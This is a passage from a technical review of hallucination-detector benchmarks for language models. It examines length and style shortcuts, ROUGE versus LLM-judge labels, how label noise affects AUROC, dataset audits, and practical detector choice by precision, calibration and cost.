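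### What survives of the argument

The warning about HaluEval still holds, mainly because of the evidence from Namjoo and colleagues. A high score on HaluEval's question-answering part can't show that a detector detects hallucinations, and the same is true of two thirds of HaluBench. MedHallu has a weaker shortcut, and length is only one part of it. Word count alone scores 0.71, compared with 0.82 for all six features.

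*PARALLAX* does not show that most detectors fail when the data has no shortcuts. One of its two comparison datasets has a strong shortcut, and on the other, some studies got much higher scores with similar detectors.

TruthfulQA is harder to judge. According to the companion page *judging by the cover*, 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the negation features, their classifier's AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. But the questions invite misconceptions, so "No" is often the right way to begin. Negation is therefore a real clue on questions of this kind, though it won't help with others. SAPLMA scores less than 4 points above the six-feature classifier on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any result within 5 points of their control as an artifact, so if they used this better control, SAPLMA's score would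 count as an artifact too.

Similar AUROCs don't prove that two methods use the same information, though. A more informative test is to reverse the shortcut and see whether the detector's score falls. Namjoo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on nine models' representations of TruthfulQA's answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answer was a bare statement. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 27% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to rely on style.

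They also built a cleaner training set. Their procedure repeatedly removes the pair whose difference in style most helps the six-feature classifier and refits the classifier, then restores any pairs that do no harm. This left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the six-feature classifier's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.53. Trained on these pairs, the Llama-based classifier picked the true answer in 45% of the reversed pairs, compared with 24% after training on random subsets of the same size. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. Cleaning made no clear difference (61% against 63% for Llama) on another 131 pairs, which a language model had been told to write naturally, without shaping the style either way. A probe that relies on a shortcut may therefore work well on data where the shortcut holds and fail on data where it doesn't.

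### Length as a baseline detector

In HaluEval, the difference in length comes from how the dataset was built. *The Illusion of Progress* found that length also predicts errors when one model writes all the answers. The table gives average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The labels come from GPT-4o-mini and not from word overlap with a reference, since an overlap measure would itself penalize long answers.

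| Detector | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.530 |
| Length of the answer itself | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.643 | 0.644 |

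The abstract reports that simple measures of length can rival complex detectors. This is a fair description of EigenScore, which beats mean length by at most 3 points and loses to it with Mistral in the few-shot setting. It is a less fair description of semantic entropy, which beats mean length in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, ties in one and loses in one. Semantic entropy's average lead in the zero-shot setting is 7 to 8 points.

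Mean length requires ten extra samples, so it is less simple than it sounds. The standard deviation of the lengths is a crude sampling-based detector, because when a model gives ten different answers, their lengths usually vary too. Of the three measures, only the length of the answer itself needs no extra samples, and it scores below semantic entropy in every column.

EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A linear relationship with length therefore accounts for about 69% and 79% of the variance in EigenScore (the squares of the correlations). For semantic entropy, the correlations are 0.44 and 0.63. It is plausible that EigenScore mostly measures length, but these figures don't prove it, since the remaining 21% to 31% of the variance could still contain useful information about errors.

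Refusals may partly explain why answer length scores well, because Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a short answer such as "Paris". In the few-shot setting, refusals make up about 27% of Llama's hallucinations on both NQ-Open and SQuAD. They can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused far less often in that setting and mean length still scored 0.713.

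### Are wrong answers really longer?

A defender of these detectors could argue that response length is a real sign of hallucination. A model can answer in a word if it has learned the answer, but may otherwise hedge or add detail. Janiak and colleagues suggest that an early error can lead to further errors that keep the text coherent, making the response longer. If so, a detector that responds to length is using real evidence rather than a shortcut.

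The reply is reasonable for answers that the target model wrote, but it doesn't apply to HaluEval. Janiak and colleagues cite HaluEval's longer false answers as a sign that verbosity and hallucination are fundamentally linked. But ChatGPT wrote those false answers on request, and its instructions allowed extra words, so they are poor evidence of what models do when they make mistakes.

Answer length can be a real signal of hallucination and still be fragile, because an instruction to answer in complete sentences could remove most of the difference in length without changing the model's knowledge. Matching correct and hallucinated answers by length can show whether a detector detects anything beyond length.

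Suppose a model gives 60 short answers, 12 of them wrong, and 40 long ones, 28 of them wrong. The 40 wrong and 60 correct answers form 2,400 pairs:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer long, correct answer short | 1,344 | 95% in the right order | 72.5% |
| Wrong answer short, correct answer long | 144 | 5% | 72.5% |
| Both short or both long | 912 | 50% | 72.5% |
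| All pairs (AUROC) | 2,400 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The two detectors have the same overall AUROC, but A does no better than chance when the answers have the same length. Simply flagging longer answers, with half a point for each tie, would score 0.75, which is better than A. B provides useful information beyond answer length. A comparison would show this difference if it also reported the AUROC for pairs of similar length.

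Researchers should also repeat the test on other tasks and with a prompt that fixes the form of the answer. In summarization with a word limit, for example, correct and wrong summaries will probably have similar lengths. If EigenScore kept its AUROC there, it would be measuring more than length. If its AUROC fell to 0.5, its results on short questions would be weak evidence of how well it works in other uses.

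### Controls that a comparison should include

Four controls that take little work to run would make a table comparing detectors much easier to interpret. Any control that needs training should use the same training and test items as the detectors.

| Control | What it uses | What a score well above 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Number of words in the answer | Detectors may be measuring length, so the comparison needs length-matched pairs |
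| Text only | Surface features of the answer, without the question or source | Correct and false answers differ in style |
| Question only | The question and any source, without the answer | Some questions are harder, and a detector can score well by recognizing them |
| Shuffled labels | Everything the detector uses, after training on randomly reassigned labels | The test procedure has a fault |

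A text-only control should be too simple to know facts. Namjoo and colleagues mention a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% accuracy on a later version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. That figure is hard to interpret, because a language model may recognize a false statement without being told the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reports that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The format matters here, because the tree can compare the answer choices with one another, while a detector that scores one answer at a time cannot.

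The question-only control matters most when a model writes its own answers. Suppose half the questions are hard, with 90% wrong answers, and half are easy, with 10% wrong. A program that flags every hard question has an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any answers. Such a program may well be useful to a service that needs to identify risky questions, but it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the hard questions. If a dataset pairs every question with one correct and one false answer, the question-only control must score 0.5, and a detector can't raise its score by recognizing hard questions.

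Shuffling the labels only helps if the researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead shuffled the test labels 30 times, left the trained detector unchanged, and took an average AUROC near 0.50 as reassurance. Any fixed set of scores has an average AUROC of 0.50 against randomly shuffled labels, so a faulty procedure would give the same result.

Retraining on shuffled labels can reveal some faults that inflate scores, such as choosing a detector's settings on the test data. OpenHalDet's rule of reversing any detector that scores below 0.5 is a mild example of that fault. With a test set of about 100 responses, like the one *PARALLAX* used for RAGTruth, a detector that had learned nothing would average about 0.55 under that rule. But shuffling can't reveal a shortcut in the dataset, such as a link between style and label, because it breaks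 that link along with every other link to the labels.

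## How accurate are the labels, and can their errors change the ranking?

Some labelling mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 without changing their order. Others favour particular detectors and can change which one ranks first.

### Where labels come from

Labels have three main sources: word overlap with a reference answer, an LLM judge, and human annotators.

The usual overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, and F1 combines the two. In *The Illusion of Progress*, an answer with an F1 below 0.3 counts as hallucinated. These examples from the paper all get the wrong label:

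| Question | Model's answer | Reference | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 1813 | 0.15 | Hallucinated |
| What does a topographic map show? | Elevation | Relief | 0 | Hallucinated |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | Correct |

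The first kind of error is the most common. If the reference is a single word, an answer of n words that contains it has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer of six or more words is labeled hallucinated.

An LLM judge can recognize a paraphrase. Janiak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer by comparing it with the reference. Human annotators often make the same comparison, so a wrong reference can mislead all three labeling methods. When the question is whether a document supports an answer, judges and annotators read the document instead of a reference answer.

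### What changed when a judge replaced ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors on the same answers with both kinds of automatic label. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B and no examples in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Rank | Judge labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.825 | 1 | 0.632 | 4 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 2 | 0.686 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 3 | 0.742 | 1 |
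| Perplexity | 0.709 | 4 | 0.700 | 2 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.521 | 5 | 0.605 | 5 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 6 | 0.515 | 6 |

eRank measures how many dimensions a model's activations spread over, and LogDet is a related measure. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank as a hallucination detector themselves. With ROUGE labels alone, they could have presented it as the best of the six. They describe it instead as a negative result that shows how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

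The labels differ mainly because ROUGE marks many correct answers as wrong. It counted 24% of Llama's answers as correct, while the judge counted 43%. Answer length, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.834 under ROUGE labels, higher than any detector in the table, but 0.616 under judge labels.

The study's most quoted figure is a 45.9% drop, for perplexity on NQ-Open with Mistral-7B. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 26.8 points, or 31% of the first score. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing by the lower score. Another of its tables divides by the ROUGE score, so eRank's average drop with Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Guessing scores 0.5, so comparing how far each score is above 0.5 is more informative. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 35.2 points to 8.4, a loss of about three quarters.

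The true change could be even larger. None of the AUROCs in the study is below 0.5, so Janiak and colleagues may have chosen each detector's direction after seeing the labels. If so, a high score from the same detector could have indicated hallucination under ROUGE's labels but a correct answer under the judge's, and the reported AUROCs would not show this reversal.

Some detectors score higher under judge labels than under ROUGE labels. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832, and perplexity and LN-Entropy rose too. The effect of switching labels also depends on the prompt. With five short example answers in the prompt, eRank's average drop with Llama shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%, probably because the model's answers then looked more like the references.

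### How well the judge agrees with people

To check whether judge labels are more accurate than ROUGE labels, Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.799 among the annotators. Against the human consensus, it was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE.

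The last two figures are evidently kappas as well. Together with the reported precision and recall, they fit only one set of counts:

| | 70 hallucinated answers | 130 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels as hallucinated | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE labels as hallucinated | 67 | 100 |

The judge agreed with people on 173 of the 200 answers (86.5%), and ROUGE agreed with them on 97 (48.5%). Each missed only three hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers. The paper's discussion describes ROUGE as precise but likely to miss hallucinations, but its table shows the opposite. The table is consistent with the abstract and with the low share of answers that ROUGE counts as correct.

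The gap in accuracy between ROUGE and the judge would probably be smaller in a random sample, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed. The methods can differ in accuracy only on such answers, so the gap grows with their share of the sample. An appendix suggests that the methods disagreed on all 200 answers, but that's impossible, since each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations. The counts imply that they disagreed on between 76 and 130.

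A judge's accuracy also depends on the task. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), an LLM with reference answers labelled short answers to questions about videos. Two annotators who hadn't seen its labels agreed with it on 97.6% of 293 answers. Judges do worse when checking an answer against a long document. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that judges agree with people notably more often when shown other, human-labelled answers based on the same document, but this method requires human labels for every document.

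### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a share a of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share b of the answers labelled correct are really hallucinated. Suppose also that the errors are random, meaning that within each true class, the detector's scores have nothing to do with which answers got the wrong label. Let A be the detector's true AUROC. To find the measured AUROC, draw one answer from each labelled class. There are four possibilities:

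| Labelled hallucinated, really | Labelled correct, really | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Correct | Correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Correct | Hallucinated | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC, M. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides simplifies it to

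$$M-0.5=(1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

If a and b are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, and a true 0.80 as 0.74. The gap between the two detectors shrinks from 10 points to 8, but their order stays the same because the factor 1 − a − b is the same for every detector. The order would reverse only if a and b added up to more than 1. Chance variation doesn't shrink with the gap, so a researcher needs roughly 56% more test answers to detect the difference equally well. The label errors also cap the measured AUROC at 0.90, even for a perfect detector.

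*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. The paper calls the measured AUROC "unbiased" when label errors are random, but its derivation shows that such errors move the AUROC towards 0.5, leaving only the expected order of the detectors unaffected.

The shares a and b depend on the base rate as well as on the labeller. If a labeller gets 10% of each true class wrong, a and b are both 0.1 when there are 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers. With 100 hallucinated and 900 correct answers, the same labeller marks 90 hallucinated answers and 90 correct ones as hallucinated, so a is 0.5 and b is about 0.01. A true AUROC of 0.90 would then be measured as about 0.70. The same labeller can therefore produce much less useful labels for a target model that rarely hallucinates.

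### Errors that favour a detector

ROUGE's errors can't be random in this sense. With Mistral and no examples in the prompt, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of the NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct. If these errors were random, even a perfect detector would score at most 0.83. But under ROUGE labels eRank scored 0.925 and answer length scored 0.934, so both must have been predicting ROUGE's mistakes as well as the model's.

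A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 of them long, and 100 correct answers, 40 of them long. One detector scores long answers above short ones and does nothing else. The other checks facts, has a true AUROC of 0.80 and is unaffected by length. Now a labeller marks the 40 long correct answers as hallucinated and makes no other mistakes:

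| Labels | Length detector | Fact-checking detector |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Long correct answers mislabelled | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The errors are random for the fact-checking detector, with a equal to 40/140 and b equal to 0, so its AUROC shrinks as the formula predicts. They are not random for the length detector. All 60 answers still labelled correct are short, while 90 of the 140 labelled hallucinated are long.

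*The Illusion of Progress* gives a real example of labels that depend on length. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. Under ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repeat and 0.964 with four. It also rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The paper doesn't name the detector. The AUROC values before repetition match perplexity's on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, but not on SQuAD.

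Repetition probably causes the increase by changing the labels. After four repeats, an answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 0.33 and still counts as correct, while the F1 of a correct answer twice as long as the reference falls from 0.67 to 0.18. Only answers about as short as the reference are then still labelled correct, and a detector whose scores depend on length can easily identify them.

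Santilli and colleagues ran a broader test with eight uncertainty measures, four models, four question-answering datasets and seven ways of labelling answers. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Answer length did well under labels based on word overlap or embeddings but came last under labels from judges.

Sequence probability is one detector that benefits, because ROUGE is more likely to label longer answers as hallucinated. The detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and treats a low product as suspect. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so the detector also rates longer answers as more suspect.

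To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. A prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed most with the human labels. ROUGE-L recall came next. It required all the reference words to appear in the answer in order. Recall doesn't penalize long answers, but it would accept "Sydney or Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

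Many of the other methods depended heavily on the threshold that separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. Published studies that label answers by ROUGE-L have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. A threshold that suits one dataset can give nearly every answer in another dataset the same label.

Length is the easiest bias to find, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect, because they raise a model's uncertainty and make overlap with the reference less likely. Researchers can check for such biases by having people relabel a sample of answers. If a detector gives higher scores to correct answers mislabelled as hallucinations than to other correct answers, the label errors are raising its AUROC.

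### Label noise in TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset that includes deliberately noisy labels. It contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from given documents of up to 94,000 characters. About 35% of the answers are hallucinated.

Even after two rounds of training, a single annotator's label was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes on each sentence and took the majority. They report a kappa of 0.46 for cases with three independent votes, which is only moderate agreement.

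An answer in TRIVIA+ counts as hallucinated if any sentence in it does. This is common practice, but it can make human labels depend on answer length too. If annotators wrongly flag 3% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, they will wrongly flag 6% of faithful two-sentence answers and 26% of faithful ten-sentence answers.

Chen and colleagues made three sets of noisy labels that imitate real mistakes. The first contains an LLM judge's verdicts. The second adopts the dissenting votes of particular annotators, as if those people had been poorly trained. The third replaces some final labels with randomly chosen dissenting votes, as if quality control had been poor. A fourth set, for comparison, flips labels at random. These are the F1 scores of five detectors under each set of test labels:

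| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Judge with optimized prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Particular annotators' dissents | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Randomly chosen dissents | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |
| LLM judge's verdicts | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |

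Random flips reduced the spread between the best and worst detectors from 3.1 points to 1.3. The fine-tuned model moved from last to first, but this doesn't contradict the derivation, because differences this small could easily be due to chance on a test set of only 645 answers. F1 also depends on the base rate and on a threshold, which Chen and colleagues chose on the test set for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model.

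Label errors from human disagreement did less damage than random flips, although 15% of the labels were wrong in each case. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mainly about hard answers, which the detectors often misjudge too. Changing the labels on these answers turns some of a detector's mistakes into apparent successes and some of its successes into apparent mistakes. A random flip usually affects an easy answer that the detector had judged correctly, so it usually adds an apparent mistake.

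Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned model's F1 on clean test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of noise. Random flips lowered F1 as much as realistic noise did, although the paper's introduction singles out realistic noise as the harmful kind.

### When the judge is also a competitor

The judge with examples scores 0.692 against the clean TRIVIA+ labels and 0.929 against labels taken from another judge's verdicts. That other judge appears to be the detector in the second column of scores, since its labels are 74.9% accurate and the detector's accuracy is 0.749. The paper gives the noise level as 15% for every set, but about 25% of this judge's labels must be wrong. Scored against its own verdicts, the judge would be perfect, which is presumably why that cell is empty. The next two detectors are the same judge with different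 prompts, so they repeat many of its mistakes, and its labels count those mistakes as correct.

Part of the increase in F1 comes from the base rate, because the judge flagged about 47% of the answers, while only 35% were hallucinated. Accuracy separates the two effects better:

| Detector | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Judge with examples | 0.738 | 0.930 |
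| Fine-tuned model | 0.727 | 0.685 |
| Judge with optimized prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 |

Only the two detectors related to the labeller improved. The judge with the optimized prompt moved from last of these four to second.

Using a different model as the labeller reduces this problem but may not remove it, since different language models can make the same mistakes. A trained detector that isn't itself a judge can also benefit by learning the labelling judge's tendencies, as the probes in OpenHalDet may have done. The simplest safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the test set and check whether their labels give the same ranking.

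### What audits of existing datasets found

Human labels can also be wrong. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared grounding checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets. It assumed the human labels were accurate and listed this as a limitation. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 1,749 statements from those datasets and three others. Four language models checked whether a document supported each statement. If a model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges found no fault in the model's reasoning, two people reviewed the case.

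They reviewed 344 statements and found that 117 were mislabelled and 159 were ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous statements and scored the checkers again. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, multiplied by 100:

| Checker | Before | Rank of 9 | After | Rank of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
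| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell behind three general-purpose models. This is good evidence that label errors can matter for close rankings, but the audit may have favoured those models. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four language models disagreed with it, so the audit could move labels towards the models' verdicts but could not correct an error that all four shared with the annotators. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but they included o1, which comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the undisputed labels would show how much this matters.

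Mislabelled and ambiguous statements make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn that this isn't an estimate for the original datasets, because they had already removed many unclear statements and balanced the two classes.

Two re-annotations of RAGTruth found many more hallucinations than the original annotators did. According to Greyling, the two original annotators of each response agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, but they could still have missed the same errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 responses, called RAGTruth++, that raised the number of hallucinated spans from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also made their own larger re-annotation, RAGTruth-Enhance, with 2,675 responses. An LLM disputed the labels of 1,546 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed those. The revised labels contain 1.68 times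 as many hallucination cases as the original ones.

Missing labels lower the scores of detectors that correctly flag hallucinations the annotators missed. A detector trained on those labels can also learn to miss the same hallucinations. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, has a precision of 0.92 but a recall of only 0.23 on RAGTruth++. Yu and colleagues introduce RT4CHART and report in the same paper that it was the best detector on both re-annotations, RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance. RT4CHART uses an LLM to check answers claim by claim, and an LLM also chose which labels to review in RAGTruth-Enhance, so its result on that dataset needs independent confirmation. Its result on RAGTruth++ is stronger evidence because two annotators reviewed the responses independently.

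When a language model disagrees with a human label, the label isn't necessarily wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had three LLM judges check 176 answers that RAGTruth lists as free of hallucinations. Qwen flagged 74.4% of them, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. The annotators may have missed many errors, but the judges' rates differ, so they can't all be right, and a judge that flags nearly every answer isn't useful for labelling. The study doesn't establish whether the annotators or the judges were right.

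Some versions of RAGTruth mix human and model-generated labels. *LEMON* (2026) keeps the human labels for responses by three older models and adds responses by three newer ones, labelled by Qwen2.5-32B. If a detector does worse on the newer models' responses, the cause could be the change of model or of labeller.

How much such errors matter depends on how many there are and how close the competing methods' scores are. In image recognition, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on the ImageNet dataset. Removing the label errors did not change the overall ranking on one standard accuracy measure, but the models ranked very differently on the images whose labels needed correcting.

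### When annotators reasonably disagree

Some labels are disputed because there is no single right answer. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a checker has to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United to accept a statement as supported. Whether the checker may use that knowledge depends on the rules of the task. In another example, a document gives a figure as 1000.3 and the statement rounds it to 1000. Clearer instructions can settle some of these cases. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, for example, annotators should mark a sentence as unsupported if it correctly gives Pete Docter's job at Pixar but the article doesn't mention the job.

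*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes discarding the disputed items as one of two ways to handle the disagreements that remain. This gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real use, where disputed statements still occur.

Seo and colleagues also scored the checkers on the ambiguous statements alone, using the original labels, and o1 scored 9.4, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. The low scores have a simpler explanation. A statement could enter this group only if a strong language model had contradicted its label, so similar models were bound to do badly.

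A benchmark can also keep the annotators' votes instead of reducing them to one label, and compute AUROC from the votes directly. Suppose three of four annotators call answer X hallucinated and one of four calls answer Y hallucinated. X then counts as 0.75 of a hallucinated answer and 0.25 of a correct one, and Y the reverse. The case where X is hallucinated and Y is correct has a weight of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the opposite case has a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A detector that ranks X as more likely to be hallucinated than Y gets 0.5625 of the total weight of 0.625, an AUROC of 0.90. This is the highest score any detector can get on these two answers, because the annotators themselves disagree.

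## How can a published comparison be used to choose a detector?

Someone choosing a detector for a service needs to know how often its flags will be right, how many hallucinations it will miss, and how long it will make users wait, none of which AUROC measures.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of correct ones. With a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 answers are hallucinated. The detector flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 correct answers, so only 30% of its flags are right. With a base rate of 40%, it flags 320 of the 400 hallucinated answers and 60 of the 600 correct ones, and 84% of its flags are right. For a base rate π, recall R and false-alarm rate F (the share of correct answers flagged),

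$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this to tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of those GPT-5.1 flags are actually fabricated. By the formula, its recall is only about twice its false-alarm rate. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the fabricated references, but fewer than 3% of the references they flag are fabricated.

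The study points out that ranking detectors by precision gives the same order at every base rate, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of R to F. The best choice can still change with the base rate. Suppose detector A flags 50% of hallucinated answers and 1% of correct ones, detector B flags 90% and 20%, and a missed hallucination does as much harm as ten false alarms. Over 1,000 answers with a base rate of 2%, A's mistakes do as much harm as about 110 false alarms, and B's as much as 216. At a base rate of 40%, A's do as much harm as 2,006 false alarms and B's as much as 520. B is therefore a much better choice at the higher base rate, even though A has higher precision at both.

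*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows, using a detector from another field, that precision can drop sharply from one dataset to another. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two datasets in which 100% and 82% of the items were positive, but was 0.183 on a third in which 10.5% were positive. Precision on the first dataset had to be 1 because there were no negative items to flag wrongly. The formula for precision predicted 0.177 on the third dataset, but only with the recall measured there, which a user can't know without labels from that dataset.

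### Thresholds and calibration

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another even if AUROC is the same on both. Suppose a detector's scores for correct and hallucinated answers each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. On short answers, the average score is 0.2 for correct answers and 0.6 for hallucinated ones. On long answers, which leave more room for harmless variation, the averages are 0.7 and 1.1. AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. On short answers, a threshold of 0.4 flags 84% of the hallucinated answers and 16% of the correct ones. On long answers, the same threshold flags nearly all the hallucinated answers but also 93% of the correct ones.

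Thresholds would be easier to choose if scores were calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 were hallucinated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by score and averages the gaps between each group's average score and its actual share of hallucinations, giving larger groups more weight.

Cherif found that self-consistency had the second-highest pooled AUROC of six detectors but a calibration error of 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, although 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. A user who set the threshold at 0.5 would have missed most of the hallucinated answers. Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error, 0.083, but ranked only fourth by AUROC. A detector can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. About 57% of the answers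 were hallucinated, so a program that gave every answer a score of 0.57 would have almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5.

Users who have their own labelled answers can fit a curve that converts a detector's scores into probabilities. If the curve always rises, AUROC doesn't change. But the probabilities are right only for the base rate in the data used to fit the curve. Suppose a probability of 80% is accurate when 40% of answers are hallucinated. If the base rate falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the odds fall from 4 to 1 by a factor of 12.7, and the true probability is 24%.

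Users without labels can still set a threshold based on how many answers they can review. If staff have time to review 100 of every 1,000 answers, the service can flag the 100 with the highest scores. This controls the reviewing workload, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations the detector misses.

### Access, delay and cost

Some detectors can be ruled out before comparing accuracy. Probes can't be used if the target model is closed, and perplexity and self-evaluation can't be used if the vendor doesn't provide token probabilities. If a service shows text as the model generates it, a detector that needs the whole answer can only add a warning afterwards.

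Detectors also differ widely in how long they take to run. Li and colleagues measured the time each detector took to process up to 100 examples, including the time to collect evidence such as extra samples. They call this Cost@100 and report the average over four datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B on one GPU. The AUROCs in the table (multiplied by 100) come from their full evaluation of the same model, because the timing test used too few answers to measure accuracy.

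| Detector | Extra tokens generated per example | Cost@100 in seconds | AUROC, question answering | AUROC, science | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 71.2 | 51.3 | 54.4 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Self-reported confidence | 3 | 10.9 | 63.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 | 68.5 | 57.7 | 77.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 443.8 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
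| SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore | 224 | 444.0 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 68.3 |

SelfCheckGPT takes about 100 times as long as perplexity and does no better on question answering, but it scores 23 points higher on science problems. Whether repeated sampling is worth the extra time therefore depends on the task. SAPLMA looks fast and accurate, but its time doesn't include labelling its training answers.

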